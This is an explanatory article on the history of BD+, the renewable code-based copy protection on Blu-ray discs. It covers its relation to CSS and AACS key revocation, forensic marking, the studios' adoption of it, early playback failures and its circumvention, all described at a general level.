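# BD+: the renewable security code on Blu-ray discs and how it was circumvented

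## Blu-ray copy protection and the problem of broken players

BD+ is a copy-protection layer for films on Blu-ray discs. A studio that uses it deliberately damages parts of the film and puts a small program, the content code, on the same disc. The player runs this program in a virtual machine, a simple computer simulated in software or firmware so that the same program works the same way on every player. The program supplies what the player needs to repair the film. Each new disc can carry a new program, so a studio can change its protection without changing the players already in people's homes. Cryptography Research, an American security company, designed the system that BD+ came from. Programmers first circumvented BD+ in November 2007, and for some years afterwards studios kept changing the protection on new releases and programmers kept finding ways around it.

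Encryption normally keeps a message from an outsider who lacks the key, but a film disc is meant to be decrypted for its buyer. The buyer owns both the disc and the player, so everything needed for decryption is in the buyer's home. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003) point out in *Self-Protecting Digital Content* that a player that works without a network connection must leave the factory with all the keys for every disc it will ever decode.

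A strong cipher is little help here, because it is easier to take the keys from the player or copy the film once the player has decrypted it. Players that run as programs on a PC are the easiest to attack, since the owner controls the computer and can freeze the program at any moment and search its memory for keys. One successful attack is enough, because the attacker can share the keys or a finished tool with everyone else. Kocher and colleagues, of Cryptography Research, thought it practically inevitable that some player would be broken in any widely used format. They had patents pending on an alternative, which is a reason for some caution about their view, but this had already happened with DVD.

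### The DVD's fixed scheme

The Content Scramble System (CSS), the encryption on DVD films, placed all of its protection in the player. Its rules were the same for every disc, so a player with valid keys could decrypt any film sold for its region. CSS used a secret, home-made cipher with 40-bit keys. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, which defeated the protection by decrypting DVD films without a licensed player.

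The designers of CSS expected to lose some keys, so they intended studios to master new DVDs that players with a revoked manufacturer's keys could not decode. Kocher and colleagues report that poor use of cryptography let attackers get round this. They also doubt that it would have worked anyway, because consumers would not have tolerated the revocation of a major manufacturer. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), a security consultancy's comparison of two protection schemes, gives a slightly different account, in which all players of one model shared their keys. In either case, revoking a set of keys would have left a very large number of players unable to play any future films.

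After 1999, the copy protection on every DVD could be bypassed, including on discs released later. New discs had to work in existing players, which supported only the broken scheme. Replacing it would have made every DVD player already sold obsolete.

Kocher and colleagues also blame the incentives of player makers, who paid for security but lost nothing when it failed. Some sold players with a secret sequence of buttons that switched off the regional lock, apparently on purpose, because such players sold well. Cryptography Research stopped auditing CSS players after finding that its clients wanted written assurance that their players were not the "least secure" on the market, and had no interest in fixing the faults.

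### How AACS replaces keys

The successor to CSS was the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which a group of electronics companies, software companies and film studios developed for Blu-ray and for its rival format, HD DVD. It dropped the secret cipher for AES, a public standard, with 128-bit keys. It also gave the licensing body, AACS LA, a way to shut individual players out of future discs. The volume on pre-recorded video in AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) sets out a chain of keys from the player to the film:

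1. AACS LA supplies the manufacturer with a set of 253 secret device keys for the player. A set may belong to one player alone, or several may share it.
2. The player reads the media key block from the disc. This is a table of encrypted copies of a single secret, the media key. An unrevoked player can use its device keys to decrypt one of the copies.
3. The player combines the media key with the Volume ID, an identifier that the factory records on the disc in a form consumer recorders cannot write. The formula is Kvu = AES-G(Km, IDv), where Km is the media key and IDv the Volume ID. AES-G decrypts the second value with the first as key and then combines the result, bit by bit, with the second value again, which makes the calculation very hard to run backwards.
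4. With the resulting key, Kvu, the player decrypts the title key, a random number that the disc factory chose for this film.
5. With the title key it decrypts the film.

Someone who has a player's device keys can derive the title key for any disc that the player accepts, whereas a title key alone decrypts only one film.

Revocation takes place in the media key block, which has to admit millions of uncompromised players and exclude a few. A separate entry for each player would make the block impossibly large. The general volume of AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) instead describes a branching tree of keys, with every player at the tip of a branch. A player can use its device keys to calculate every key in the tree except those on the path from its own tip down to the root. All the other players can therefore calculate the key at that tip, but the player itself cannot.

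In a group of eight players, numbered 1 to 8, AACS LA can exclude player 3 by encrypting the media key with the key at player 3's place in the tree. The other seven can calculate that key and recover the media key. To exclude players 3 and 4 together, it uses the key at the fork where their branches meet, which neither can calculate. Excluding players that are far apart in the tree, such as 3 and 7, takes two entries. Each half of the tree also has its own set of keys, so one entry admits players 1, 2 and 4, and another admits 5, 6 and 8. On average the block needs 1.28 entries per revoked player, so its size depends on the number of revocations and hardly at all on the number of players sold.

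On a disc with an updated media key block, a revoked player computes the wrong media key, so every later step fails. It still plays its owner's older discs, because their media key blocks have not changed.

### What revocation cannot do

AACS LA can revoke a set of keys only if it knows which set has leaked. In early 2007 Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published a series of blog posts on this problem. CITP's *AACS* explains that an attacker who publishes device keys lets anyone decrypt every existing disc but also shows AACS LA which keys to revoke. A more careful attacker keeps the device keys secret and gives out only title keys, perhaps through a website where people send in data from their discs and get title keys back.

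AACS has a way to trace the player whose keys such a website uses. The authority sends the site a phony disc header that only half of all players could decrypt, checks whether it returns a title key, and repeats the test, halving the number of suspect players each time. Narrowing down a million players would take about twenty rounds if the site used one player's keys and responded correctly. A site that used several sets of keys or restricted who could send requests would be harder to trace.

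Pirated films can also contain evidence of which player was used to copy them. Besides its device keys, each player has 256 sequence keys, which make different players show slightly different versions of the film. Independent Security Evaluators examined an early form of this marking and thought it weak. With the parameters then proposed, tracing was unlikely to succeed until an attacker had copied four to six films on the same player, and players are cheap to replace. An attacker who located the varying passages could also cut them out, losing ten to thirty seconds of film.

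Revoking a player's leaked keys, even promptly, does not protect discs already in circulation, and this can make it unwise to revoke them at all. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) models this as a game between the authority and one attacker who has secretly extracted a player's device keys and publishes a few title keys every week. The attacker has a reason to hide the device keys as long as they still work on new discs. Once the authority revokes them, the attacker may as well publish them and expose the entire back catalogue. The authority therefore has to weigh protecting new films against exposing old ones. An attacker who understands this can release title keys just slowly enough that revocation would do more harm than good.

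BD+ was meant to fill a different gap. Revoking players one at a time makes sense only if each one is hard to break into. But the hard part is usually finding the method, and a method that works on one unit tends to work on every other unit of the same model. Independent Security Evaluators call this a device-class compromise. If AACS LA revokes the attacker's player, the attacker can buy another, repeat the procedure and get fresh keys. If the attacker has published the method, anyone else can do the same. AACS LA can end this only by revoking the whole model, which would leave thousands of innocent owners unable to play new films, a result that neither the manufacturer nor the studios could easily accept.

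Revoking a PC player does less damage, because its owner can download a new version with new keys. AACS LA revoked two such programs in April 2007. A standalone player with no network connection is harder to update.

Metzger (2007), in the mailing-list message *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, argued that schemes of this type suit satellite broadcasters quite well. A broadcaster loses little when it invalidates a key, because it has no stock of content beyond the signal it is currently sending. It also has a continuing relationship with its subscribers and can send them new hardware. A film studio's discs are already in warehouses and homes, and the studio usually doesn't know who owns the players.

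### Three layers, and two kinds of renewal

On 10 August 2005 the Blu-ray Disc Association, the industry group behind the format, announced that Blu-ray would have three layers of protection. According to *Blu-ray Disc Association Adds New Copy Protection Features* (2005), AACS was the foundation. The second layer, ROM Mark, was aimed at factories that mass-produce counterfeit discs, which the association said cost the film industry more than $3 billion a year in lost revenue. ROM Mark is a hidden identifier that only equipment available to licensed disc manufacturers can put on a disc. The Blu-ray volume of AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012) specifies ROM Mark as the method of recording the Volume ID, which a player needs at the third step in the chain of keys. A counterfeiter who copies all the ordinary data on a disc therefore still lacks the Volume ID. ROM Mark does not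 stop a person who buys a genuine disc from extracting the film.

BD+ was the third layer. The association described it as a way for studios to respond to organized attacks through "dynamic updates of compromised code", and said that it would affect only players that had been attacked. It was promising that studios could deal with a compromised player model without disrupting the model's honest owners.

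Engineers call this property renewability, the ability to restore security after a break without replacing devices already sold. AACS LA also calls AACS renewable, which is true within limits. AACS can renew only the set of keys that a disc will accept. A new media key block does not change how a player uses its keys, hides them or handles the decrypted film, because those procedures are part of the player. If the fault lies there, the new keys can leak in the same way as the old ones.

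The alternative is to replace code. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, 2004), a conference talk on the design behind BD+, contrasted "static" protection, where an upgrade means a new player, with protection delivered anew on each disc. If attackers find a way to read the keys out of a popular model, key renewal has AACS LA revoke the units it can identify and wait to identify more. With code renewal, the studio's next disc carries a program that detects that model and treats it differently. Independent Security Evaluators suggest that such a program might patch the player's firmware, ask the owner for an authorization code, or use its own software for the steps that the player no longer performs safely. Owners keep their players, and attackers have a new program to study. The consultancy was judging specifications before there was any BD+ disc to attack, so its list describes what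 the design permitted and is not evidence that studios could do it in practice.

Like revocation, code renewal can protect only later releases. The program on a disc cannot be changed after pressing, so attackers have unlimited time to defeat it, and a tool that succeeds will work on every copy of that disc. Independent Security Evaluators accepted this limit and called the protection "time-limited". They still considered it valuable because they believed piracy does most of its financial damage in the first few weeks after a film's release, so a program that resists attack for those weeks prevents most of the harm. On that reasoning, the key measure is the lag between the release of a protected disc and the first public tool able to copy it.

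## 2002–2005: the proposal to put the security program on the disc

In April 2003 Cryptography Research, then a company of eight people, began promoting Self-Protecting Digital Content (SPDC), a design that moved the security program from the player to the disc. Paul Kocher, the company's president, had developed it with Joshua Jaffe, Benjamin Jun, Carter Laren and Nate Lawson. Markoff reported in *Plan Would Use Software, Not Devices, to Fight Piracy* (2003) that Hollywood and the record companies were pressing computer makers to build copy protection into the hardware of every PC. Kocher thought such protection was "brittle", a strong shell around completely vulnerable software.

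### From broken players to managed risk

Kocher and colleagues' argument for SPDC starts from the expectation that someone will break at least one player in any popular format. A format stays in use for many years and many manufacturers build players for it, which gives attackers time and targets. If the protection is static, with its rules fixed in the player, a studio can at best respond to a break by revoking the players it manages to identify.

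Revoking a player does not fix failures in other devices. A player may send the film in encrypted form to a mixer, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for a display. If attackers extract the display's keys, the mixer will keep sending it films, and revoking the player won't help because the player is working properly. Kocher and colleagues wanted a program on the disc to check the whole chain of devices before letting the player decrypt anything.

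They did not think any designer could foresee all such failures, so they took credit cards as their model. A card's magnetic stripe is fundamentally insecure, yet the card networks had kept fraud below 0.1 percent by looking for suspicious transactions and then declining them or asking for more proof of identity. The networks could reduce fraud further only by turning away more honest customers, so they stop at the point where a further reduction would cost more than it saved. A studio could treat piracy the same way, by finding out how pirates made their copies and spending on countermeasures in proportion to the damage.

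Studios can tolerate a higher rate of piracy than banks can of card fraud, because piracy costs them possible sales while fraud takes actual money. A stolen film is also harder to turn into cash than a stolen card. But a bank can check a purchase while it is happening, and a disc player has to work without a network connection. The studio must set its rules before the disc is pressed, and it learns about an attack only later, often from the pirated copies. It therefore needs to be able to change the rules on its next disc and to tell from a copy how the pirate made it.

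Under the proposal, the player would run a security program from the disc in a virtual machine and give it information such as the player's model and software version, any attached devices, and whether the user had asked to play or copy the film. The program could have the player perform calculations with its secret keys but could not read the keys. It would then determine whether and how to decode the film. For example, a studio might allow high definition only on well-protected players, or impose no restrictions on a film it did not mind people copying.

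Such a program could also deal with problems nobody foresaw when the format was designed. Kocher and colleagues give the example of a publisher that wants to stop shops from renting out the discs of a set separately. The program on the second disc could check the player's history for the first disc.

They estimated that a processor running a million instructions per second, with 128 kilobytes of memory, would be enough for basic security, and that the design would add no more than a few cents to the cost of making a player. An anonymous critic on the Cryptography mailing list, Nomen Nescio (2003), complained that they gave no justification for the processor figure. The critic also pointed out that the program could use only the cryptographic functions already built into players. A studio could change its rules as often as it liked, but it could not adopt a new kind of cryptography that required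 functions missing from widely used players.

### Responsibility moves to the studios

SPDC was also meant to correct the incentives that had weakened CSS, under which player makers paid for security and studios lost money when it failed. With the program on the disc, studios would choose and pay for the protection themselves. Player makers would still have to protect their keys and run the virtual machine correctly. Kocher and colleagues expected them to do this well even after the format had succeeded, because studios could reserve their newest and most attractive films for the players they trusted.

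In *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, Anderson (2008) called SPDC "a very neat idea" because studios could respond to a break themselves, without working through trade associations, standards bodies or manufacturers.

The incentive for manufacturers is less certain. It works only if studios are willing to reduce the picture quality for owners of a popular player, and Kocher and colleagues had doubted that consumers would accept the revocation of a major manufacturer under CSS. The threat is easier to believe than revocation because a worse picture is a milder penalty than a disc that won't play, but people who had paid for a high-definition player would still lose the high-definition picture.

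Kocher and colleagues also conceded that some kinds of copying were beyond any player or disc technology:

- **Perfect copies of discs.** A player can reject discs made on consumer recorders, but it cannot tell an exact factory-made copy from the original. Stopping professional counterfeiters would remain a job for the police.
- **Analogue recording.** Anyone can record the signal on its way to a screen or loudspeaker.
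- **File sharing.** Once someone has made an unprotected copy, nothing in the player can stop it from spreading.

They expected older films to be pirated more than new ones and compared the contest to a game of chess. In an interview with Fisher, *Cryptography Guru Paul Kocher Speaks Out* (2003), Kocher said the company was building "a stalemate", in which attackers would break the security of one film and the studio would have countermeasures ready for later films.

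### Forensic marking

To choose a countermeasure, the studio has to know which player the pirate used. An ordinary watermark, a hidden signal that recorders detect and obey, is poorly suited to identifying the player. Recorders need a standard detector, and an attacker will eventually take one apart. The attacker can then keep making small changes to the picture and rerunning the detector until it no longer finds the mark.

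A forensic mark has no standard detector in the player. The disc carries two slightly different versions of certain frames, and each player decodes only one version of each. The sequence of versions in a pirated film works like a serial number. It can survive even a poor recording of the screen, as long as the publisher can still tell which version of each frame is present. An attacker with a single copy does not know which frames have a second version or how the versions differ.

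An obvious attack is to combine the output of several players to mix their marks. Kocher and colleagues gave the example of a 90-minute film at 30 frames per second, which has 162,000 frames. The publisher makes two versions of 1 percent of the frames, or 1,620, and a random half of all players can decode each version. A pirate mixes the output of four players, out of a billion in use.

The publisher looks at the first marked frame in the pirated copy and considers every possible group of four players. If no member of a group could have decoded the version in the copy, that group is innocent. Each player has a 1/2 chance of being unable to decode it, so the chance for all four is 1/16, and a wrong group survives the test with probability 15/16. The publisher repeats the test for every marked frame. For k pirate players among N, and p marked frames, the expected number of wrong groups still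 under suspicion is:

(1 − 1/2^k)^p × C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k players from N. For four players, Kocher and colleagues replaced it with 10^36, which is simpler and larger. This gives (15/16)^1620 × 10^36, or about 3.9 × 10^−10, which agrees with their published figure of fewer than 4 in 10 billion. They rounded an intermediate step slightly too far, but this does not affect the result. With the exact number of four-player groups, the answer is 24 times smaller, about 1.6 × 10^−11.

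The formula has a more serious weakness, because it treats every wrong group as unrelated to the real one. Suppose the pirate compares the four copies and, wherever they differ, keeps a version that at least two of them share. Any three of the real players will then include at least one that could have decoded it. No frame can rule out a group of those three and one innocent player, so billions of wrong groups remain possible. The real players would still stand out, since each would be in billions of the remaining groups and an innocent player in only a few, but the publisher could not identify the guilty four directly, as in the example.

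Nomen Nescio raised a different objection to the same example, pointing out that if the pirate uses five players, the expected number of wrong groups rises from less than one billionth to more than 10^20. This is correct, though by the same formula the publisher could restore the original result by marking about 3,800 frames, or 2.3 percent of the film. However, each additional player more than doubles the number of marks needed, and ten players would require more marks than the film has frames.

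A film can carry more than one mark per frame. In a conference talk the following year, Kocher said that two versions could differ by a single byte, so a disc would have room for a virtually unlimited number of variations. He left the choice of codes to resist collusion to the studio.

Such codes already existed, and Kocher and colleagues had cited a well-known design by Dan Boneh and James Shaw. When Rivest (2003), a cryptographer at MIT, brought it up on the mailing list, an anonymous contributor (2003) worked out what it would require. The design needed about 49,000 marks, enough for 30 percent of the frames, to trace four colluding players among a billion with a one in a thousand chance of error. It needed about 119,000 to trace five. It would identify only one member of the group for certain purposes of revocation, and the pirate could replace that player and continue.

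### Would tracing stop anyone?

Members of the mailing list also argued about whether tracing would matter to a serious pirate. Markowitz (2003) pointed out that someone prepared to combine five players would hardly be put off by having to replace one that a studio had disabled. On this view, the scheme was suited to tracing ordinary people who put their own copies on file-sharing networks.

Carter Laren of Cryptography Research described the target differently in The Register's *Cryptography Research wants piracy speed bump on HD DVDs* (2004): "We would rather chase professional pirates than College students." A studio might even let people make copies for friends, because it would act only when a copy turned up in circulation. The player's owner would then see a message saying that the studio's films would no longer play and giving a telephone number to call. Markowitz's objection applies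 most strongly to professional pirates, who could treat new players as a business expense.

In a message that Rivest quoted, a defender of the scheme replied that the expense could be considerable, because removing most of the marks might take fifty or sixty players. The defender added that the pirates would have no detector to check whether they had succeeded, and that anyone who paid them for the work would leave a money trail.

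Simon (2003) compared the problem to the theft of cinema prints. A person could get a print by bribing a junior cinema employee, yet print copying had never become a major problem for the studios. Making piracy more than trivially difficult might therefore be enough. Grigg (2003) answered that every additional film print is expensive to make, whereas digital copies cost almost nothing once the first one exists. Under SPDC, pirates would face a fixed cost for each film, and they would pay it for the ten or so biggest films of the year. Studios also have the most to lose on those films, so piracy could do most of its damage even at a low overall rate.

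The owner of a player used for piracy might also be innocent, because a thief might have used it or the owner might have sold or lent it. Grigg doubted that a studio could prove its case to a jury with statistics of this kind, and suspected that pirates could plant false leads. Nomen Nescio, this time defending the design, replied that a studio would not need to go to court or know who owned the player. Satellite television companies disabled pirate cards in a similar way, and when a paying customer complained that a card had stopped working, they sent a new one. A pirate could not ask for replacements very often without attracting suspicion.

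The comparison is weaker for discs because a film studio has no list of subscribers to check. The studio would have to decide whether to believe an unknown caller, and someone would have to pay for a new player.

### The 2005 evaluation

According to The Register, by late 2004 the studios were asking for both parts of the proposal: security logic that could be renewed and forensic marks that would help track pirates. The groups behind Blu-ray and HD DVD were both considering SPDC when Independent Security Evaluators published its comparison of SPDC and AACS on 10 May 2005.

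Cryptography Research (2005) announced the results the same day and stated that it had commissioned the study. It said that it had no other commercial links with the evaluators' company and that the evaluators alone were responsible for the contents. However, Cryptography Research was selling one of the two systems in the comparison it had paid for, and the groups behind both disc formats were then deciding whether to buy that system.

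Independent Security Evaluators worked from specifications: version 1.0b for the SPDC virtual machine, version 0.95a for its interface with the player, and the public draft of AACS, revision 0.90, dated 14 April 2005. They also used some supplementary slides and documents. They considered four things that an attacker might want to do:

1. use a film in a way the studio does not allow;
2. make a copy that nobody can trace;
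3. obtain a film's keys and play it on an unauthorized device;
4. find an easily repeated attack that defeats the whole system, including its means of renewal.

How far the attacker could get depended on how much of the player was already compromised.

| Scenario | AACS alone | AACS with SPDC |
|---|---|---|
| Output only: the attacker can record what comes out of an intact player | Recording remains possible, but marks can identify the player | Much the same |
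| Single device: the attacker has opened one player, and repeating this would be expensive | The attacker can publish keys for existing films; revocation protects only later ones | The keys are not enough without the disc's program or an exact imitation of the player |
| Device class: the attacker can open any player of one model | The attacker replaces each revoked player, unless the authority revokes the whole model | New discs can detect the model and limit what it does, or repair it |

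The evaluators concluded that AACS alone was not enough once attackers had compromised players. They rejected the suggestion that strict rules for manufacturers would prevent attackers from compromising a class of devices, because one manufacturer's mistake could affect the whole system.

The evaluators also found faults in the AACS draft. Anyone who had a film's title key could write new rules for the film's use and authenticate them, because the same secret key both created and checked the authentication code. A disc drive signed its answers to a PC without including the type of request, so an attacker between the two could alter a request and make the PC accept the wrong information as genuine. The evaluators recommended corrections for both. These were ordinary drafting errors with little bearing on the choice between keys and code. The case for SPDC rests on the device-class scenario,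 in which the studios would have no good response even if AACS worked exactly as specified.

### Two predictions

The evaluation contains two claims that later attacks could test. The first is that SPDC could ensure that the effort spent attacking one film was "not transferable to any future titles". Each disc could carry a new program, so attackers would have to start again with each release. The virtual machine had features to make these programs hard to read, such as a changing instruction filter, and some of the programs' calculations depended on keys held only in genuine players.

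This prediction depends on studios writing new programs. In estimating the cost of SPDC, the evaluators assumed that one program could serve many films until a widespread break occurred. That would keep development and testing costs low, but an attacker who defeated the program on one film would have defeated it on all of them. Studios would pay for separate, heavily disguised programs only later, after revocation had failed.

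According to the second statement, an attacker who can easily extract a player's keys "and has the ability to precisely emulate the legitimate device in software" would bypass SPDC's protection. This limits the first prediction, because an attacker with an emulator that imitates the player does not need to understand the program on each disc. The work of building the emulator could therefore carry over from one film to the next.

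The evaluators thought attackers were extremely unlikely to build a perfect emulator if manufacturers designed their players with care. It would have to reproduce the player's processor, its timing and the behaviour of its hardware. If attackers built an imperfect one, the studio's next disc could carry a program that relied on something the emulator lacked.

An imperfect emulator could still copy the discs already on sale if it gave the right results for everything their programs checked. The studio could add a new check to the next disc, provided that all genuine players passed it, and the attackers could then add the missing behaviour to their emulator. How long the protection lasted would depend on how quickly each side responded.

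The evaluators considered even a delay of a few weeks valuable. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted that copy protection could achieve this. In *Loser*, a January 2005 IEEE Spectrum article about AACS, he said he would be impressed if the studios slowed commercial pirates down by two weeks, and that no technical measure had ever been shown to affect them.

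### HD DVD turns it down

The makers of HD DVD were more immediately worried about whether the discs would play. A film that carries its own program can introduce its own bugs, which may appear only on certain players. Independent Security Evaluators had treated testing as a small cost when many films shared one program. That cost would grow if studios changed their programs often and had to test each one on every player model in use.

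A working group of the DVD Forum, the industry body behind HD DVD, told a meeting on 13 July 2005 that it had voted to reject SPDC and keep AACS. Crockford (2005), who attended, was amazed that the group was still making such decisions when HD DVD was planned to be in shops for that year's holiday season. Princeton CITP's *HD-DVD Camp Disses Blu-Ray DRM* quotes a trade press report that attributed the rejection to concerns about playability and reliability. Andy Setos, Fox's head of engineering, replied in the same report that the Blu-ray group had come to a different conclusion.

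## 2005–2007: adoption by the studios and the first protected discs

Twentieth Century Fox announced its support for Blu-ray on 29 July 2005, sixteen days after the DVD Forum heard that its working group had rejected SPDC. The backers of HD DVD replied the same day in a statement carried by ecoustics, *HD DVD Responds to Fox Announcement in Support of BD* (2005). They claimed their format was just as secure and repeated the concerns about playability and reliability. Twelve days later, the Blu-ray Disc Association adopted BD+.

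*About SPDC*, a page from Rambus, which later bought Cryptography Research, describes how the 2003 proposal became a product. Cryptography Research worked with Fox, Sony and Panasonic on specifications, usage rules and tests. Its engineers helped the first player makers build the virtual machine. They also wrote content code and the tools that studios needed to add it to their discs.

### Fox's choice and the format contest

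Blu-ray's founders had been seeking the studios' support since 2002. In *The Emergence of De-facto Standards* (2015), Den Uijl, who worked for Philips, one of the founders, dates Fox and Disney's decision to back Blu-ray to autumn 2004. In return, the founders agreed to the three layers of protection, region codes, a wider choice of video compression and a new system for interactive features. HD DVD had only AACS and no region codes. An electronics executive quoted by Den Uijl said this difference mattered particularly to Fox and Disney because they had fewer but very strong titles and found it harder than other major studios to release a film worldwide on one date.

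BD+ was thus one of several concessions. Mike Dunn, the head of Fox's home entertainment division, later called it "a key factor in our decision to publish on the format" in a press release from BD+ Technologies (2007), the company that licensed BD+. Fox was one of the company's owners. In the same release, an executive of Lionsgate, a studio with no stake in the company, named copyright protection as a major reason for supporting Blu-ray.

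By den Uijl's count, three of the six largest studios had committed solely to Blu-ray by the end of 2004, and the other three solely to HD DVD. Sony owned one of Blu-ray's three, so without Fox and Disney the format would have had no major studio from outside the group that created it. If BD+ helped bring in Fox, it may well have kept Blu-ray competitive with HD DVD.

Copy protection mattered much less in the later stages of the contest. Sony built a Blu-ray drive into its PlayStation 3 games console, which it sold at a loss. By the time Toshiba gave up HD DVD in February 2008, Sony had sold about 10.5 million of the consoles. Manufacturers had sold about 800,000 other Blu-ray players and fewer than 900,000 HD DVD players of all kinds.

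Warner, the last major studio releasing films in both formats, chose Blu-ray in January 2008. According to den Uijl, it did so because Blu-ray had more players in homes and its discs were outselling HD DVDs by about three to one. Warner also negotiated discounts from Sony, rumoured to be worth $400 million to $500 million. The software company SlySoft had announced its first circumvention of BD+ two months before Warner's decision, but this evidently did not deter the studio.

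In August 2007 Paramount dropped Blu-ray for HD DVD, a decision that is also hard to explain by copy protection. Hackers had begun to break AACS, the only protection on HD DVD, eight months earlier, and BD+ was ready for use. Paramount cited HD DVD's technology and lower manufacturing costs. It and DreamWorks Animation were rumoured to have received about $150 million in cash and promotional guarantees.

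Den Uijl and de Vries (2013) conclude in *Pushing technological progress by strategic manoeuvring* that the market for games consoles and support from companies decided the contest. Rambus states that BD+ "has been credited as playing a prominent role" in Blu-ray's victory, but does not say who credited it. The evidence supports a smaller claim, that BD+ helped recruit Fox early.

### A launch without BD+

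Blu-ray and HD DVD both needed AACS before they could go on sale, and AACS was late. In February 2006, Widescreen Review (2006) relayed reports that BD+ was causing the delay, even though HD DVD did not use it. The AACS group released an interim version, and the first HD DVD player reached Japanese shops on 31 March. Samsung's BD-P1000, the first Blu-ray film player, followed about three months later at $999.

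At first, Blu-ray discs carried only the other two layers. BD+ Technologies said that all Blu-ray players on the market already had BD+ features, but it did not release updated specifications until June 2007, so manufacturers had been selling players for a year before studios could put a BD+ program on a disc.

Meanwhile, Fox stopped releasing Blu-ray films. In February 2007 it postponed eleven titles, including some from MGM, whose discs it distributed. High-Def Digest's *Fox Reshuffles March/April Blu-ray Line-Up* (2007) lists them. In June, High-Def Digest noted that neither Fox nor MGM had released a Blu-ray film since April and that both were reportedly waiting for BD+.

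The timing fits this explanation. The postponements began within two months of the first attack on AACS, and in August, two months after the specifications came out, Fox and MGM announced 29 releases. But the announcement also came shortly after Paramount's move to HD DVD, as the trade magazine TWICE reported, when Blu-ray's backers had other reasons to want good news. If Fox was waiting for BD+, it gave up about six months of sales, which is better evidence of how much it valued the protection than its press releases are.

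### Who did what under the licences

Panasonic, Sony and Fox had formed BD+ Technologies as a joint venture in 2006. The list of documents and bodies that BD+ Technologies publishes shows how the venture divided the work:

| Participant | Part in the system |
|---|---|
| Adopters | Make players or chips that contain the virtual machine |
| Content participants | Release films with BD+; a separate agreement covers a test on one title |
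| Eligible code developers | Write the content code |
| Key Issuing Center | Issues the system's keys |
| Test centres | Verify that players handle BD+ correctly |
| Eligible Certification Entity | Certifies BD+ discs |
| Interim Disc Playability Test Center | Tests whether discs play |

Player makers had to include BD+, but studios could choose whether to use it on their discs. The Blu-ray Disc Association's *ROM Content Protection* lists BD+ as one of three protection systems that licensees must build into their products, as set out in a table of obligations. CDRinfo's *BD+ Specifications Released* (2007) reported that the requirement covered film players, games consoles and PC playback software.

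The licences also limited how freely a studio could respond to an attack. Anderson praised SPDC because a studio could respond without going through the manufacturers, but under the procedure that CDRinfo describes, the manufacturer had a part to play:

1. A studio that suspects that someone has hacked a player can start a "hack study".
2. The manufacturer of the suspected player confirms the hack.
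3. The studio can then commission and release content code that detects the hack and responds to it.
4. If ordinary content code proves unable to deal with the hack, the studio may use native code, which runs directly on the player's own processor instead of in the virtual machine.

Such safeguards make sense because a faulty countermeasure could stop honest owners from watching a film, and faulty native code could do worse damage to the player. But a manufacturer has little to gain from confirming that its product is insecure, and each week the study takes gives pirates another week to use the hack.

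### Discs that would not play

Fox released the first two BD+ discs, *Fantastic Four: Rise of the Silver Surfer* and *The Day After Tomorrow*, on 2 October 2007. Ars Technica, quoted by Technology Liberation Front (2007), described BD+ as "being rushed out" soon after the specification was completed, partly because of the attacks on AACS.

Some licensed players could not play the discs. The fullest accounts are Engadget's *Fox's new Blu-ray titles with BD+ won't play in all players* (2007), High-Def Digest's report of 4 October, BetaNews' *New Blu-ray Features Freeze Older Players; Updates Coming*, and Sound & Vision's *Fox' Blu-ray Blame Game Not Driving Consumers to HD*, in which the reviewer timed two of the players.

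| Player | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung BD-P1200 | Did not play the discs; displayed a red screen asking for a firmware update that did not exist | New firmware by 10 October |
| LG BH100 | Did not play the discs | LG promised new firmware within days |
| Samsung BD-P1000 | Accounts range from a long delay to stuttering, freezing and complete failure | New firmware on 12 October |
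| CyberLink PowerDVD, a PC program | Some users reported problems | An upgrade, which did not help everyone |
| Sony PlayStation 3 | Loaded the discs in 30 to 40 seconds; some owners reported problems | Firmware already available |
| Pioneer BDP-94HD | Took about three minutes to reach the first studio logo | None reported |

Both discs also had games written in BD-J, the version of Java that Blu-ray uses for interactive features, and BetaNews reported that the combination of BD+ and BD-J was the suspected cause. It argued that a player with outdated BD+ support should have displayed a plain warning, and that nobody on the user forums had described one. However, Engadget described a red screen on the BD-P1200 that was much like such a warning, and Sound & Vision reported that Samsung's publicists called the remedy a "BD+ firmware update". BD+ was therefore probably at least part of the trouble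 on the Samsung players. The slow loading is easier to attribute to BD-J, since Sound & Vision found that waits of around three minutes were common with BD-J discs.

Fox put the responsibility on the manufacturers. Steve Feldstein, a senior marketing executive at the studio, said that consumers "should lobby their hardware manufacturers" for new firmware, as High-Def Digest reported on 5 October. Sound & Vision found it hard to believe that Fox had not tested the discs on players from Samsung, a big name in Blu-ray, and arranged for an update before the release.

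Samsung acted quickly. High-Def Digest found on 10 October that BD-P1200 owners could already get the new firmware by connecting the player to the internet, and that the discs then played properly, although some readers had found the installation slow and buggy. Two days later Samsung put an update for both models on its website. Gear Live's *Samsung BD-P1000 and BD-P1200 Blu-ray players get new BD+ firmware tomorrow* (2007) explained that owners could download it to a computer, burn it to a disc and load the disc into the player.

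Complaints continued in February 2008, when Audioholics reported that a BD-P1200 owner had sued over Blu-ray films that would not play. According to the suit, Samsung had confirmed that it did not intend to provide any more firmware to fix the problem.

The Blu-ray Disc Association had promised in 2005 that BD+ would affect only players that had been attacked. But the people who could not watch these two films had only bought licensed players, and they could not have avoided the discs because, as Engadget pointed out, the packaging did not mention BD+. BD+ was supposed to let studios renew their protection without changing the players, but the first programs seem to have exposed faults that only the manufacturers could correct. The same could happen again whenever a new program used a part of the virtual machine that earlier programs had not.

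### The ten-year forecast

In July 2007, before any BD+ discs were available, the analyst Richard Doherty of the Envisioneering Group predicted that BD+ "won't likely be breached for 10 years". It was first circumvented about four months later. Slashdot's *Analyst Says Blu-ray DRM Safe For 10 Years* brought the quotation to a wide audience, having taken it from a forum user who had read it in a trade magazine.

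Doherty had added that if anyone broke BD+, "the damage would affect one film and one player". This part of the forecast attracted less attention, but it comes closer to the purpose of the design, which was to limit how useful each break would be. The damage could stop at one film only if the next disc carried a program that the same attack could not defeat. The program also had to distinguish the compromised player from all the others to confine the damage to that player.

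Slashdot readers were already arguing over whether this was realistic. One thought that a complete break would require a virtual machine that exactly matched a genuine player's, which would be much harder than extracting keys. Another replied that a player sold now must be able to play discs made years later, so the procedure for running their programs has to stay the same. Once attackers understood that procedure, new programs would just be more data for it to process. Independent Security Evaluators had made a similar point about emulators two years earlier.

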